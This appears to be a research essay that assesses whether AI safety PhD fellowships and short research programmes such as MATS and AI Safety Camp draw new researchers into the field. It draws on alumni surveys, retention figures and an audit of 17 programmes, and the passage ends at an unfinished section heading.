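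The dislike of debt probably matters less for machine learning PhD students, because few of them pay for their own PhDs, though some still owe money from their undergraduate degrees. A fellowship could recreate the law school's conditions by asking fellows to repay their stipends if they took certain jobs. But a company that badly wanted to hire a fellow could cover the repayment with a signing bonus. The employment pledge attached to the Buterin fellowship is a different way to influence which jobs fellows take.

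Teach For America recruits graduates to teach for two years in schools in poor areas. It scores its applicants, and Dobbie and Fryer used the cutoff to compare people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed. Their 2015 paper *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes* reports that serving made people more likely to work in education afterwards and more optimistic about poor children's prospects. The evidence comes from a survey of past applicants, so it may overstate the effect if people who had stayed in education were more likely to reply.

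The programme resembles a short safety fellowship more than a PhD. In both, people who may never have done the job try it for a limited time alongside others who care about it, and some decide to continue. Rejected applicants could have become teachers by another route, yet fewer of them worked in education, which suggests the experience changed some people's plans. Safety fellows may find it harder to continue, because there are far fewer vacancies for safety researchers than for teachers.

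Industry pay limits how far either result applies here. A fellow who receives $10,000 a year more than an assistant for five years gains $50,000 in total. If a company then offers the fellow $150,000 a year more than a university or non-profit can, the extra salary would match that $50,000 in four months. These figures are invented, but the problem is general, because the stipend has ended by the time the graduate chooses an employer. Any remaining influence has to come from what the fellow learned, whom they met, or what they now think is important.

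The pay gap matters less if the graduate can do safety research at a company, as many now can. A funder that only wants more people working on safety can count a job on a company's safety team as a success, but one that wants researchers independent of the companies would have to keep paying after the PhD, for example by funding research posts at universities and non-profits. A larger student stipend would do little to close the gap, although a graduate with savings and no debts can more easily afford to take the lower-paid job.

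## Who receives the PhD fellowships in AI safety

The two best-known PhD fellowships in AI safety gave students very different amounts of freedom. The Open Phil AI Fellowship, now closed, let promising machine learning students decide what to study, in the hope that they would choose work that improved AI's long-term effects. The Vitalik Buterin fellowship, now paused, limits its funding to research on preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

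The choice of fellows limits how many people either programme could bring into safety research, since some were already there.

### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, announced a class of fellows each year from 2018 to 2022. It announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). According to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), fellows received a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 for research costs, and tuition and fees every year until the end of the fifth year of the PhD. Full-time students in any country could apply, with any research topic in AI.

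The fellowship's programme page, which Coefficient Giving still hosts, told applicants that they could change topic within AI as they saw fit, whatever interests they had described. Open Philanthropy published a list of sample topics centred on alignment, most of which concerned reward learning (training systems to learn what people want), reliability on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, or interpretability. But it encouraged applications on other subjects and expected fellows to find promising directions that it had not listed.

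Open Philanthropy selected fellows for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and an interest in making AI's long-term, large-scale effects a central focus of their research. It then gave them what it called a "broad mandate" to work out which research was most valuable. It planned to bring them together once or twice a year to discuss their work. Any steering would therefore come from persuasion and contact with other fellows rather than from conditions on the funding.

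The table gives figures from Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* announcements. The sums are estimates of the total cost over five years.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 5 | 397 | $1,000,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | not published | $1,840,000 |

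The 2021 figures are inconsistent. Open Philanthropy lists five fellows but describes a class of four costing $1,000,000. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, had earlier described a class of five costing $1,300,000, so one fellow may have given up the award. The 2018 estimate also changed, from $1,135,000 in Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* to the figure in the table.

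Fewer than 3 percent of applications succeeded in the first four rounds. About 1,100 were unsuccessful, some perhaps from repeat applicants. The best rejected applicants would make a good comparison group for the fellows, but Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published anything about what they did next.

Catherine Olsson, who investigated the 2020 grants with a colleague, said while working for Open Philanthropy that the fellows were mostly not early-career AI safety researchers. The funder's profiles of the 2020 class support this. For example, one fellow was working on cheaper ways to train models, and another was applying machine learning to physics.

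Most of the 41 fellows were at universities where strong students have plenty of other options, including 12 at the University of California, Berkeley, and 11 at Stanford. The profiles describe only six fellows as incoming PhD students, so most had probably chosen a supervisor before receiving the award. The fellowship could free these students from grant work or teaching, but it came too late to influence that choice.

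Open Philanthropy was willing to replace other funders' money. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021), an announcement for the final round, invited applications from students who already had funding but liked the programme's mission and community. This makes sense if the main benefit is the community, but it also means the stipend itself may have changed very little for some fellows.

### Why the Open Phil fellowship ended

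The last class dates from April 2022, although one of its members deferred until 2023. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have explained publicly why it stopped, but it had lost the people who ran the programme. According to *New roles on my team* (Cotra, 2023), all three main staff working on technical AI safety grants left for other roles in 2021. Asya Bergal, who had worked on the area half-time, looked after the PhD fellowship and other small grants for a while, then moved to a different team.

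Ajeya Cotra began making grants in the area in October 2022, around when a call for a 2023 class would have gone out. Cotra first had to handle an emergency, because hundreds of people had lost grants promised by the foundation of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In an interview with the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, Cotra described the technical safety portfolio of that period as "somewhat orphaned".

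Cotra also preferred to work out which research would solve which problem and then fund that research. Cotra told the interviewer that most grant decisions between 2015 and 2022 had instead depended on rules of thumb about whether someone was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. The largest result of the new approach was a call for tests of what AI agents can do, which led to about $25 million in grants. A fellowship that picks people and lets them choose the topic fits poorly with this approach. The loss of staff probably explains why there was no 2023 class, and the change of approach may help explain why nobody revived the programme later.

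### The Vitalik Buterin fellowship

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, started its fellowship programmes in 2021. It named the PhD award after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The award covers five years of tuition and a stipend. Fellows also get $10,000 for research costs such as travel and computing, and invitations to events with other researchers.

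Like Open Philanthropy, FLI accepts people who have not yet started a PhD. It refunds shortlisted candidates' application fees for up to five PhD programmes. A student who wins the fellowship before accepting a university's offer can take the money to a supervisor interested in safety. FLI has also required supervisors to confirm that they support the student's safety research, and fellows to submit a report of about a page each year. The confirmation may be weak evidence that the supervisor is interested in safety, because a professor has little reason to turn away a student with five years of funding.

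The award pays for "AI existential safety research", which the Future of Life Institute defines as two kinds of work. The first is analysis of how AI could most plausibly cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) and which research could reduce that risk. The second is technical research that could, if successful, help reduce the risk to extremely low levels.

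The FLI fellowship covers interpretability only so far as it helps researchers judge whether a system's future behaviour could cause an existential catastrophe. By default, it excludes work on preventing self-driving cars from crashing and on removing discrimination from systems that predict reoffending, though FLI calls such work valuable. The same default applies to making AI systems generally more competent. A student can still include any of these subjects in a coherent plan to reduce existential risk.

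These rules make it harder for applicants to relabel ordinary machine learning as safety research, though a good writer could probably write a suitable plan for many projects. FLI's list of results suggests that it applies the definition loosely. Some of the 15 papers listed, such as a study of how different countries moderate online content, seem only distantly related to extinction. Eleven of the 15 came from the laboratory of one fellow, Zhijing Jin, who is now an assistant professor in Toronto.

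FLI offers the fellowship to students who plan to work on existential safety, and to existing PhD students "who would not otherwise have funding" for it. With the second condition, FLI tries to screen out displacement, whereas Open Philanthropy invited students who already had money. But the condition covers only people already doing a PhD. It also concerns funding rather than intentions, so a student could meet it and still have planned to do the same research alongside a teaching job. FLI would also find it hard to check, because departments and supervisors often find money for a good student whose outside funding falls through.

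Open Philanthropy also chose at least five of the early FLI fellows for its 2022 class, and the two organisations split the cost equally. Without FLI, Open Philanthropy might well have paid the full cost. The split also helps explain why Open Philanthropy spent less on 11 fellows in 2022 than on 10 in 2020.

### The pledge to give away half of one's pay

FLI asks fellows to agree to a condition meant to keep the research community free of financial conflicts of interest. A fellow who joins certain AI companies within two years of completing the fellowship must donate half of their gross pay each month, including bonuses and stock options, to a charity that the fellow and FLI both accept. The condition applies to companies that are racing to build AI at least as capable as people and are not pushing for strong binding regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

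The rule also covers jobs on safety teams. Fellows must confirm they are aware of FLI's view that such a move is "a net negative for humanity", but they don't have to say they share it.

The effect on a fellow's choices could be large. Suppose a university offers a graduate $100,000 a year and a company offers $250,000. After the donation, the graduate would keep $125,000 of the company's salary before tax, so the company's advantage falls from $150,000 to $25,000. But the fellow could work elsewhere for two years, then join the company and keep full pay. The company could also raise its offer, although it would have to pay two dollars for every extra dollar the fellow kept.

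The pledge probably has more influence on who applies. A machine learning student who is only mildly interested in safety, and wants to keep the option of working at a large AI company, has a good reason not to apply, while one who never meant to work for such a company gives up nothing by taking the pledge. FLI therefore tends to get more committed applicants, whose plans the fellowship is less likely to change.

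FLI closed its latest round on 21 November 2025 and took no applications in the fall of 2026. It says it is pausing to reassess the programme's direction and has no timeline for a decision.

### Cooperative AI and trustworthy AI

The Cooperative AI Foundation's fellowship is now the main targeted PhD award in this group that is still recruiting. It received 240 applications for its 14 places in 2026, up 35 percent from the year before. Only applicants ranked in the top 1 percent receive living costs, which can mean two or three people, so most fellows get their PhD funding elsewhere.

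At least nine of the 14 fellows were already PhD students when the Cooperative AI Foundation announced the cohort. A small award can do little to change who supervises them, but it costs far less than a full stipend and replaces less funding from other sources. In its first round, the foundation similarly offered students who already had a stipend only enough to bring it up to $40,000 a year.

Universities run their own fellowships under broader labels than AI safety. At the University of Pennsylvania, the ASSET Center named 12 doctoral students as its 2026 fellows in trustworthy AI, with $840,000 from Amazon Web Services, an average of $70,000 each, including mentoring. All 12 already had supervisors at the university.

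The fellows' projects include explaining how language models represent concepts and measuring how uncertain a model's predictions are. Other fellows build AI systems that write code, or compress large models into smaller ones. None of the project descriptions mentions alignment. Because "trustworthy" is such a broad label, a department can support many students without asking any of them to change topic, and a funder interested in severe risks would be paying mostly for research that was already going on.

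### What fellows said they worked on when they won

Fellows' profiles in the award announcements give a rough idea of how many were already interested in safety. The count below puts each profile in one of three groups:

- Alignment or safety. The profile mentions making AI systems safe, aligning them with human values or preferences, or learning what people want.
- Reliability or interpretability only. The profile describes work to make models robust, reliable or easier to understand, but nothing in the first group.
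- Neither.

| Programme and class | Fellows | Alignment or safety | Reliability or interpretability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Phil, 2018–2021 | 30 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| Open Phil, 2022 | 11 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Cooperative AI, 2026 | 14 | 8 | 3 | 3 |

Olsson's description fits the early classes well, since fewer than a quarter of their members mentioned alignment or safety. In 2022 nearly three quarters did. By then more students were interested in the subject, and the staff who had chosen the earlier classes had left.

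FLI's involvement may also have mattered. All five fellows it shared with Open Philanthropy in 2022 mentioned alignment or safety in their profiles, compared with three of the other six. The profiles come from the same announcement, so the comparison is fairer than most. But if FLI had picked five of the 11 at random, there would still have been about a one in eight chance that all five had a stated interest.

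FLI's page lists 17 Buterin fellows but gives no profiles, so the count for that programme relies on earlier papers for the rest. Luke Bailey, Stephen Casper, Yawen Duan, Caspar Oesterheld, Alexander Pan and Lisa Thiergart had all already written on safety. That brings the total to at least 11 of the 17, and a full search of the others' papers would probably find more. An earlier version of the page listed 15 fellows and put Duan in the class of 2023 at Cambridge, while the current one puts Duan in the class of 2026 at Oxford.

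The grouping depends on how each profile is worded, and another reader might classify several people differently. Ethan Perez falls under "neither" because his profile describes training systems to answer questions that people can't, though many alignment researchers would call that one of their central problems. Two Cooperative AI fellows also fall under "neither", although they were already studying how agents cooperate, which is what their funder wanted.

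The profiles probably understate how many fellows were already inclined toward safety. Frances Ding and Meena Jagadeesan did not mention alignment in theirs, but both had Jacob Steinhardt as a supervisor, and Open Philanthropy named his laboratory as one of the groups working on alignment. Every Open Philanthropy fellow had also convinced the selectors that they were interested in AI's long-term effects.

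### What fellows worked on later

At least 23 of the 41 Open Phil fellows did research on alignment or safety during or after the award. They include 14 of the 15 who had mentioned the subject in their profiles, and nine of the other 26. The count relies on well-known papers and jobs rather than a search of everything the fellows published, so the true numbers may be higher. The table lists the nine who had not mentioned the subject.

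| Fellow and class | Research in the award profile | Example of later safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Maddison, 2018 | Tools for inference and optimisation | Testing the risks of AI agents in a simulated environment |
| Aditi Raghunathan, 2018 | Reliable and fair machine learning | Searching automatically for harmful behaviour in language models |
| Dami Choi, 2020 | Faster, more reliable and more interpretable training | Verifying what data a developer used to train a model |
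| Stanislav Fort, 2020 | Scientific understanding of deep learning | Training an assistant to be helpful and harmless |
| Peter Henderson, 2020 | Robust decision-making, reproducibility and law | Showing that further training can undo a model's safeguards |
| Ethan Perez, 2020 | Answering questions that people can't | Using one language model to find harmful outputs from another |
| Alex Tamkin, 2020 | Learning without labelled data | Monitoring how people use and misuse an AI assistant |
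| Jesse Mu, 2021 | Language and interpretability | Testing whether safety training removes hidden harmful behaviour |
| Maksym Andriushchenko, 2022 | Resistance to adversarial inputs | Measuring whether AI agents carry out harmful requests |

About a third of the fellows who hadn't mentioned alignment or safety therefore took up the subject. This share doesn't measure the fellowship's effect, because some of these nine fellows probably changed topics along with the rest of the field. Language models spread quickly after 2022, and many machine learning researchers who had never held a safety fellowship began to study how these models fail. All but one of the nine had won their awards before then.

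The method also overstates how common change is. A profile is one paragraph written on one date, while the later record covers several years, so even a person whose interests never changed has more chances to be counted afterwards. A single safety paper is also enough to count, even if the researcher works mostly on something else.

Employers may have had more influence than the fellowship. Fort, Mu, Perez and Tamkin have all worked at Anthropic, which needed people for this research and could offer large models to study. The fellowship may have made them more willing to apply, or put them in touch with people there. But the company could have recruited them anyway, since they were studying at well-known universities and publishing at the main conferences.

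An organisation that wants more people working on safety would count all nine of these careers as successes. FLI would count some of them as failures, because it believes that joining Anthropic makes the world worse, even on a safety team.

All eight members of the Buterin class of 2022 have published on safety since their awards. This is much less informative than it looks, because the fellowship pays only for safety research. The awards last five years, so fellows who began their PhDs in 2022 may still be receiving money in 2027. A good test of whether they stay in the field won't be possible until several years after that, and by then the pledge will have influenced where they work, which complicates the comparison.

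### The trade-off between broad and targeted awards

A broad award reaches more students who could change direction, but gives them little reason to do so. A targeted award ensures that fellows study safety while funded, but it appeals most to students who had already decided to study it.

In an invented example, a broad programme has 100 fellows, 60 of whom had no plans to work on safety. If the fellowship leads one in ten of those 60 to switch to safety, it adds six safety researchers. A targeted programme also has 100 fellows, but only ten had other plans. All ten must work on safety during the award, so the programme adds ten researchers for a few years. If half of them leave when the funding ends, the lasting gain is five. The two results are so close that a small change in any of these guesses would reverse their order.

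The case for a broad award therefore depends heavily on whether a community can change a student's mind. Open Philanthropy's gatherings brought students who were unsure about safety together with people like Dan Hendrycks, who was already working on it and later founded the Center for AI Safety. Friendships among fellows could have a lasting effect, and might influence a student more than a condition in a grant letter would. But a meeting once or twice a year is a small part of a PhD, and nobody appears to have measured whether the meetings changed what fellows did. Open Philanthropy could have tested this cheaply by inviting some runners-up to the same meetings.

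Some fellows with broad awards will also use the freedom to make AI more powerful, which a funder worried about AI may not want to support. Aidan Gomez, a 2019 fellow whose profile described scaling neural networks toward trillions of parameters, became chief executive of Cohere, which builds and sells language models. Noam Brown, a 2018 fellow, went on to work on reasoning models at OpenAI. Both had excellent prospects without the fellowship, so it may have made no difference to either career, but the same argument applies to the fellows a funder counts as successes.

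Targeted awards can also fund the wrong topic. A funder has to define safety research years before the fellows finish, and the important problems may have changed by then. Open Philanthropy's fellows could follow new evidence without asking permission. Buterin fellows have some room to do so, since their fellowship's definition covers arguments about which problems matter. But a student with an unusual idea may struggle to describe it in a proposal that reviewers recognise as existential safety. This is a particular problem in theoretical alignment, where researchers disagree about the right questions.

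A funder could get some of the benefits of both by keeping the condition on topic but favouring applicants with strong records in neighbouring areas, such as robustness, over those who have already written several safety papers. These applicants would have to change their research more, so some would do worse work at first, and more would leave. The funder would also have to turn down people who seem obviously better suited to the field, which selection panels find difficult.

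The choice between broad and targeted awards also depends on how popular safety is among students. In 2018 few machine learning students had considered it, so even a fellowship with little safety content might have introduced fellows to the subject. By 2026 most applicants to a leading department will have heard the arguments and seen AI companies advertise safety jobs, so they would learn less from a broad award. Selectors for a targeted award now have many more committed applicants to choose from, and will fill the places without reaching undecided students unless they look for them.

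## What safety programmes' surveys and alumni records show

Programmes that last a few months have published more about their alumni than the PhD fellowships have. Most of their figures describe where alumni work now, and very few concern where they would be working if they hadn't attended. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), the broadest check on what the programmes publish, audited 17 of them and found that none had published a comparison group of any kind.

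### An audit of 17 programmes

Thomas-Walters specialises in evaluation, is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the 17 programmes in the audit. Thomas-Walters used AI to find and extract the programmes' claims, then checked every figure against the live page. The programmes include MATS, the Anthropic Fellows Program and AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme in which small teams do a research project with a mentor. None of the 17 is a PhD fellowship.

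| What the programme publishes | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, control group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method alongside its main figure | 2 |

Programmes that mention what participants would have done without the programme ask participants to report this themselves. Yet all 17 programmes reject most of their applicants, and according to Thomas-Walters, each has the scores and contact details it would need to find out what the rejected applicants did next.

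Some programmes publish impressive figures with little explanation. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, reports that 25 percent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but does not define an impactful role or give the number of graduates. LASR Labs, a research programme, says that 90 percent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but only in recruitment posts. Talos, a policy fellowship, gives a figure of 70 percent (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations. Neither LASR Labs nor Talos has published an impact report.

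Thomas-Walters also thought that the best-funded organisations shared the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. In the comments, MATS suggested instead that the camp needed an assessment because it was struggling to raise money. MATS says it has the most money of the 17, and Thomas-Walters calls it one of the most transparent, so the pattern has at least one large exception.

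The audit covers only what programmes publish. According to the same reply, Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail several times but never released the results. Other funders and applicants therefore can't learn much from those investigations. Another commenter objected that a funder choosing between grants has a different job from an independent evaluator.

The audit prompted one programme, ML4Good, to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good runs short training courses and was not among the 17. It also said it would aim to include a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants for its next cohort.

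### What MATS participants reported

MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and published the results in September 2024. Seventy-two people replied, or 46 percent of those alumni. Among respondents, 49 percent said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control (keeping AI systems from causing harm even if they are misaligned), and another 29 percent said they were doing alignment research independently. MATS combines the two groups for a total of 78 percent.

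More than half of the alumni did not reply, so the share of all alumni who worked on alignment could be very different from the 78 percent among respondents. It would be about 36 percent if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment and about 90 percent if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the true share is probably below 78 percent.

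Some of the independent researchers may have had a year's funding and a clear project, while others may have been looking for a job. One respondent had been applying for safety positions for years and had found living on short-term grants too stressful. The 49 percent is a better starting point for a funder that wants to know how many alumni had secure jobs in the field.

Only one respondent, or 1.4 percent, reported working on AI capabilities, meaning making AI systems more powerful, compared with about 35 employed or interning in safety. MATS's later career records show eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. The records may cover newer cohorts with different careers, but the gap could also arise if alumni in capabilities jobs were less likely to answer the survey.

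In the MATS survey, 68 percent of respondents said they had published alignment research since starting the programme, most often as a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much informal safety research appears. 78 percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS.

The question behind that last figure was whether a particular paper depended on MATS. This is much narrower than additionality, the difference a programme makes to the share of people doing safety research. Someone who wrote a paper with a MATS mentor can truthfully say the paper would not otherwise exist, even if they would have spent the same months writing another safety paper. Combining the two answers also hides how sure people were. A respondent who thought there was a one in four chance that the paper depended on MATS could reasonably have chosen "possibly".

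Thomas-Walters also notes that 30 percent of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. The argument is that people this motivated would probably have entered alignment research anyway. This is plausible, but the question concerned only the stipend. MATS also provides a mentor, colleagues, housing and meals, and someone willing to forgo the stipend might still not have entered the field without the rest. The alumni also answered after they knew how useful the programme had been, and the survey could not reach people who had stayed away because the stipend was too low.

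A better question came at the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, when MATS asked its 63 participants what they would most likely have been doing that winter if it did not exist. The most common answers were:

| What participants would have done instead | Share |
|---|---|
| Independent alignment research without a mentor | 24% |
| A job at a technology company outside alignment | 21% |
| Independent alignment research with a mentor | 13% |
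| Taking classes | 13% |

Assuming no participant chose both kinds of alignment research, 37 percent expected that they would be doing such research without MATS. The share who would have worked on safety anyway may be higher, because some of the remaining participants could have found other safety work. For one of them, MATS mainly replaced another safety programme, since this person would otherwise have joined the Astra Fellowship, a similar programme in Berkeley, or failing that continued with a PhD.

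An advantage of these answers is that participants gave them before the programme could affect their memories or create much gratitude. But they cover only one winter. A software engineer who would otherwise have spent it at a technology company might still have moved into safety the next summer, so the 21 percent can't count as people MATS brought into the field permanently.

### Newer figures from MATS and Anthropic

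MATS now reports a slightly higher retention figure. In its call for summer 2026 applications, it said that about 80 percent of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and about 10 percent had co-founded AI safety start-ups. By then it had trained 446 fellows. MATS repeats the 80 percent figure on a later version of its home page and says it has trained more than 527 researchers.

In another announcement, MATS applies the 80 percent figure only to people who graduated before 2025. This restriction is sensible because around three quarters of recent fellows continue into the funded extension, so counting them straight after the main programme would mostly show that MATS was still supporting them. But MATS does not explain on any of the three pages how it traced its alumni or what it counted as safety work. "Security" was also not among the survey's categories in 2024. The rise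 from 78 to 80 percent therefore may not mean that more alumni are staying.

Over 65 percent of fellows in the Anthropic Fellows Program have published work from their fellowship, according to Anthropic, and over 35 percent of those in past cohorts joined the company full time to work on safety. Anthropic earlier reported higher figures for the first cohort, over 80 percent and over 40 percent respectively. Recent fellows have had less time to finish their papers, and a company can more easily hire 40 percent of a small group than of a large one, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the programme has become less effective.

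The hiring figure is unusually reliable, since Anthropic knows exactly whom it employs. But the programme also lets Anthropic assess people's research for months before offering them jobs. Without it, Anthropic might have hired some of the same people directly, and would presumably have filled many of the posts with others. Anthropic launched the programme for researchers and engineers who were interested in safety but unsure how to move into it. Some of them would have made the move on their own, and the published figures don't show how many.

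### Alumni of nine fellowships

Programmes have a stake in reporting good results, so a dataset compiled by an outsider is useful. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 profiles of alumni from nine AI safety and governance fellowships. Clay chose "late-stage" programmes, which could lead directly to a job. MATS accounted for 218 of the profiles.

About 80 percent of alumni were still working in AI safety. Clay produced this figure quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and judging by eye who counted, and calls it "directional". Several readers were surprised it was so high. Clay pointed out that MATS had reported a similar share, which is some support, although MATS's figure has its own weaknesses.

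The sample probably pushes the figure up. Clay could find only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who has left for an unrelated career has less reason to mention it. The dataset also contains current participants, who would raise the share further if Clay included them in that count. However, the dataset does include some alumni who moved into ordinary AI development, since about 4.5 percent of the people in it worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

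Clay also counted how many people had held more than one fellowship.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI (AI governance) | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA (AI safety and governance) | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |

Since only 12.4 percent had held an earlier fellowship, Clay suggests that the programmes mostly recruit from outside the usual fellowship sequence. That would support the idea that they bring in people who wouldn't otherwise have done safety research, though people can be committed to safety without having held a fellowship. MATS strongly recommends that applicants first take an introductory course on alignment, and most of its applicants have taken one or come through a personal recommendation. Clay also warns that people often leave less competitive programmes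 off their profiles, so the true share with earlier experience is higher.

The programmes' successes are hard to add up because some people attend more than one programme. Thirteen people in the dataset went directly between MATS and SPAR, a part-time research programme, and nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp. If one of them now works in safety, both programmes can count that person as a success, so two programmes with 100 successful alumni each may have fewer than 200 between them. Some of those alumni might also have entered the field without a fellowship.

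### AI Safety Camp's estimate

AI Safety Camp's organisers paid the consultancy Arb Research $10,000 to assess the programme. The resulting report by Holton and Yagudin (2024) is the most serious published attempt to estimate how many researchers a safety programme has added. Both of Arb's directors had attended the camp, so the assessment was not fully independent. The directors and the camp's organisers also commented on the report before publication, though Holton investigated separately.

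Holton and Yagudin traced 101 participants from three online camps, long enough after the events to see what they had done since. They worked in two steps:

1. They looked for people who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had done so afterwards, leaving out the camp project itself and anything that followed from it. There were 21, or 20.8 percent.
2. They examined these 21 more closely and removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, since these people might well have moved into safety anyway. That left eight people, or 7.9 percent, who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

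They also surveyed participants from every camp, and 24 people, about a tenth, replied. Four respondents, or 16.7 percent, said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camp was pivotal for none of the nonrespondents, the share of all participants would be four out of 249, or 1.6 percent.

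From this evidence, Holton estimated that between 5 and 10 percent of participants become safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, and was 70 percent confident in this range. That caution is appropriate because, with only eight people out of 101, chance alone gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 4 to 15 percent.

The second step could overstate or understate the camp's effect. A participant with no research experience may already have been about to start a safety PhD, while a machine learning researcher with several papers, whom this step would probably have excluded, may have turned to safety because of the camp. The method also depends on publications, so it misses people who went into policy, engineering or running organisations. Without a group of similar people who did not attend, nobody can tell which error is larger.

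Holton had expected almost no evidence of real career changes and was surprised to find several clear cases. Assuming that 5 to 10 percent of about 100 participants a year became additional researchers, the central estimates of the cost per additional researcher were $12,000 and $30,000. The full range was $6,000 to $60,000, mainly because the camp's proposed budget varied so much.

The estimate is low even though most survey respondents stayed in the field. Of the 24 people who answered, 17 (70.8 percent) were working on AI safety or had side projects in it, which is close to the retention figures for MATS and for Clay's nine fellowships. But only four of the 24 called the camp pivotal. By their own accounts, most of the people who stayed in safety would have been there without the camp.

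The estimate may not apply to other programmes. One person familiar with the camp recalled that it accepted about 80 percent of applicants in 2018, while MATS took about 15 percent in winter 2023–24. People often attend the camp first and MATS later. Someone who reaches MATS after two earlier programmes has probably already decided to work on safety, so MATS may convert a smaller share of its participants than the camp does, though it may do much more for each of them.

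### Why participants' own accounts mislead

A programme can easily achieve a high retention figure through selection. If it admitted only people with a signed contract to work in safety, it could report that nearly 100 percent of its alumni were in the field without having drawn anyone new into it. Real programmes don't go nearly that far, but they do look for commitment. Thomas-Walters cites a 2024 remark by Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's safety courses, that students sign up because the subject already appeals to them.

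Retention rates would be more informative if anyone knew what share of rejected applicants also work in safety. Ryan Kidd of MATS says that many of the applicants it rejects are very capable researchers or engineers, and that some already have experience of safety research. An 80 percent retention rate reflects a much smaller effect if 60 percent of rejected applicants now work in the field than if 20 percent do. The 60 and 20 percent figures are hypothetical, but the published records are consistent with either.

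Some programmes try to fill this gap by asking people what they would otherwise have done, but those who reply tend to have stronger feelings about the programme than those who don't. Gratitude may also affect the answers, because alumni have often made friends and collaborators there, and some still depend on the organisers or mentors for references.

Hindsight can distort respondents' answers in either direction. Some people who now have safety jobs may give the programme too much credit because they forget that they were also applying elsewhere. Others who have worked in safety for years may give it too little because they find it hard to imagine having done anything else. These errors may not cancel out.

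Testimonials are weaker evidence still, because programmes choose which ones to publish. They can also show that a programme helped people already interested in safety, rather than that it drew them into the field. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because the founders got to know one another there. That is believable, but Hobbhahn did independent alignment research before running Apollo and might have stayed in the field without founding an organisation. Thomas Larsen says MATS at least tripled the speed at which he learned about alignment. He would otherwise have been studying infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory that some researchers apply to alignment, so he was already close to the field.

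Programmes could reduce some of these problems by asking every applicant, before announcing any decisions, what they will do if rejected, and then checking what the rejected applicants did. If half of those who predicted they would leave safety were still in it a year later, the programme would have reason to discount similar predictions from the people it admitted. This would require few resources and work even for programmes too small to run a formal experiment.

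### Earlier starts and better mentoring

In reply to the audit, Kidd wrote that MATS's main goal is to get people into safety careers as fast as possible. MATS does not claim that most of its fellows would otherwise have stayed out of the field. In an earlier reply to Holton and Yagudin, Kidd wrote that without the programme, a promising junior researcher usually applies for a grant, moves to a city with a lot of safety research and hopes that a mentor answers their emails. Such a person may eventually succeed, but might lose a year or more.

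Starting a safety career a year sooner can matter a great deal, especially to people who expect dangerous AI within a few years, but it wouldn't show up in a count of safety researchers taken long afterwards. The MATS survey has only a little evidence on this. Ten percent of respondents said the programme had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months. These answers concern a single publication, so they don't show how much sooner people started their careers.

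In the same survey, 72 percent of alumni described mentoring as the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82 percent said this of their fellow participants. MATS found that mentors with very little time or experience were generally less useful. These are self-reported opinions about what helped, with the usual weaknesses, but they fit the evidence from science funding that money can't simply replace good supervision.

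Retention figures don't account for the time mentoring takes from mentors' own research. When MATS surveyed its mentors in winter 2023–24, 95 percent said that taking on another participant would have slowed their own projects. If a leading researcher spends a day a week on someone who would have learned the same things six months later, the field may not gain much. But the mentor may also get useful help and become better at leading research, which Kidd considers one of the scarcest skills in the field.

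Programmes may also help employers. Small organisations can spend a lot of time choosing between hundreds of unknown applicants, and a place at a competitive programme is a useful sign of ability. A commenter on the audit pointed out that some of what looks like a selection effect is therefore a service to employers. But this service benefits the field only if the programme selects people more efficiently or accurately than employers would.

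An alumnus who takes a job in the field does not always add a researcher to it. Thomas-Walters points out that if another applicant would have done the job equally well, the programme has only changed who holds it. Weronika Żurek, whose review of the field's shortages the audit cites, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish safety research programmes in 2026, and suggests that the field is shorter of senior mentors, managers and grantmakers than of junior researchers. A programme for beginners may therefore improve its own alumni's chances of getting a job mostly by reducing those of other programmes' alumni.

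### Following up rejected applicants

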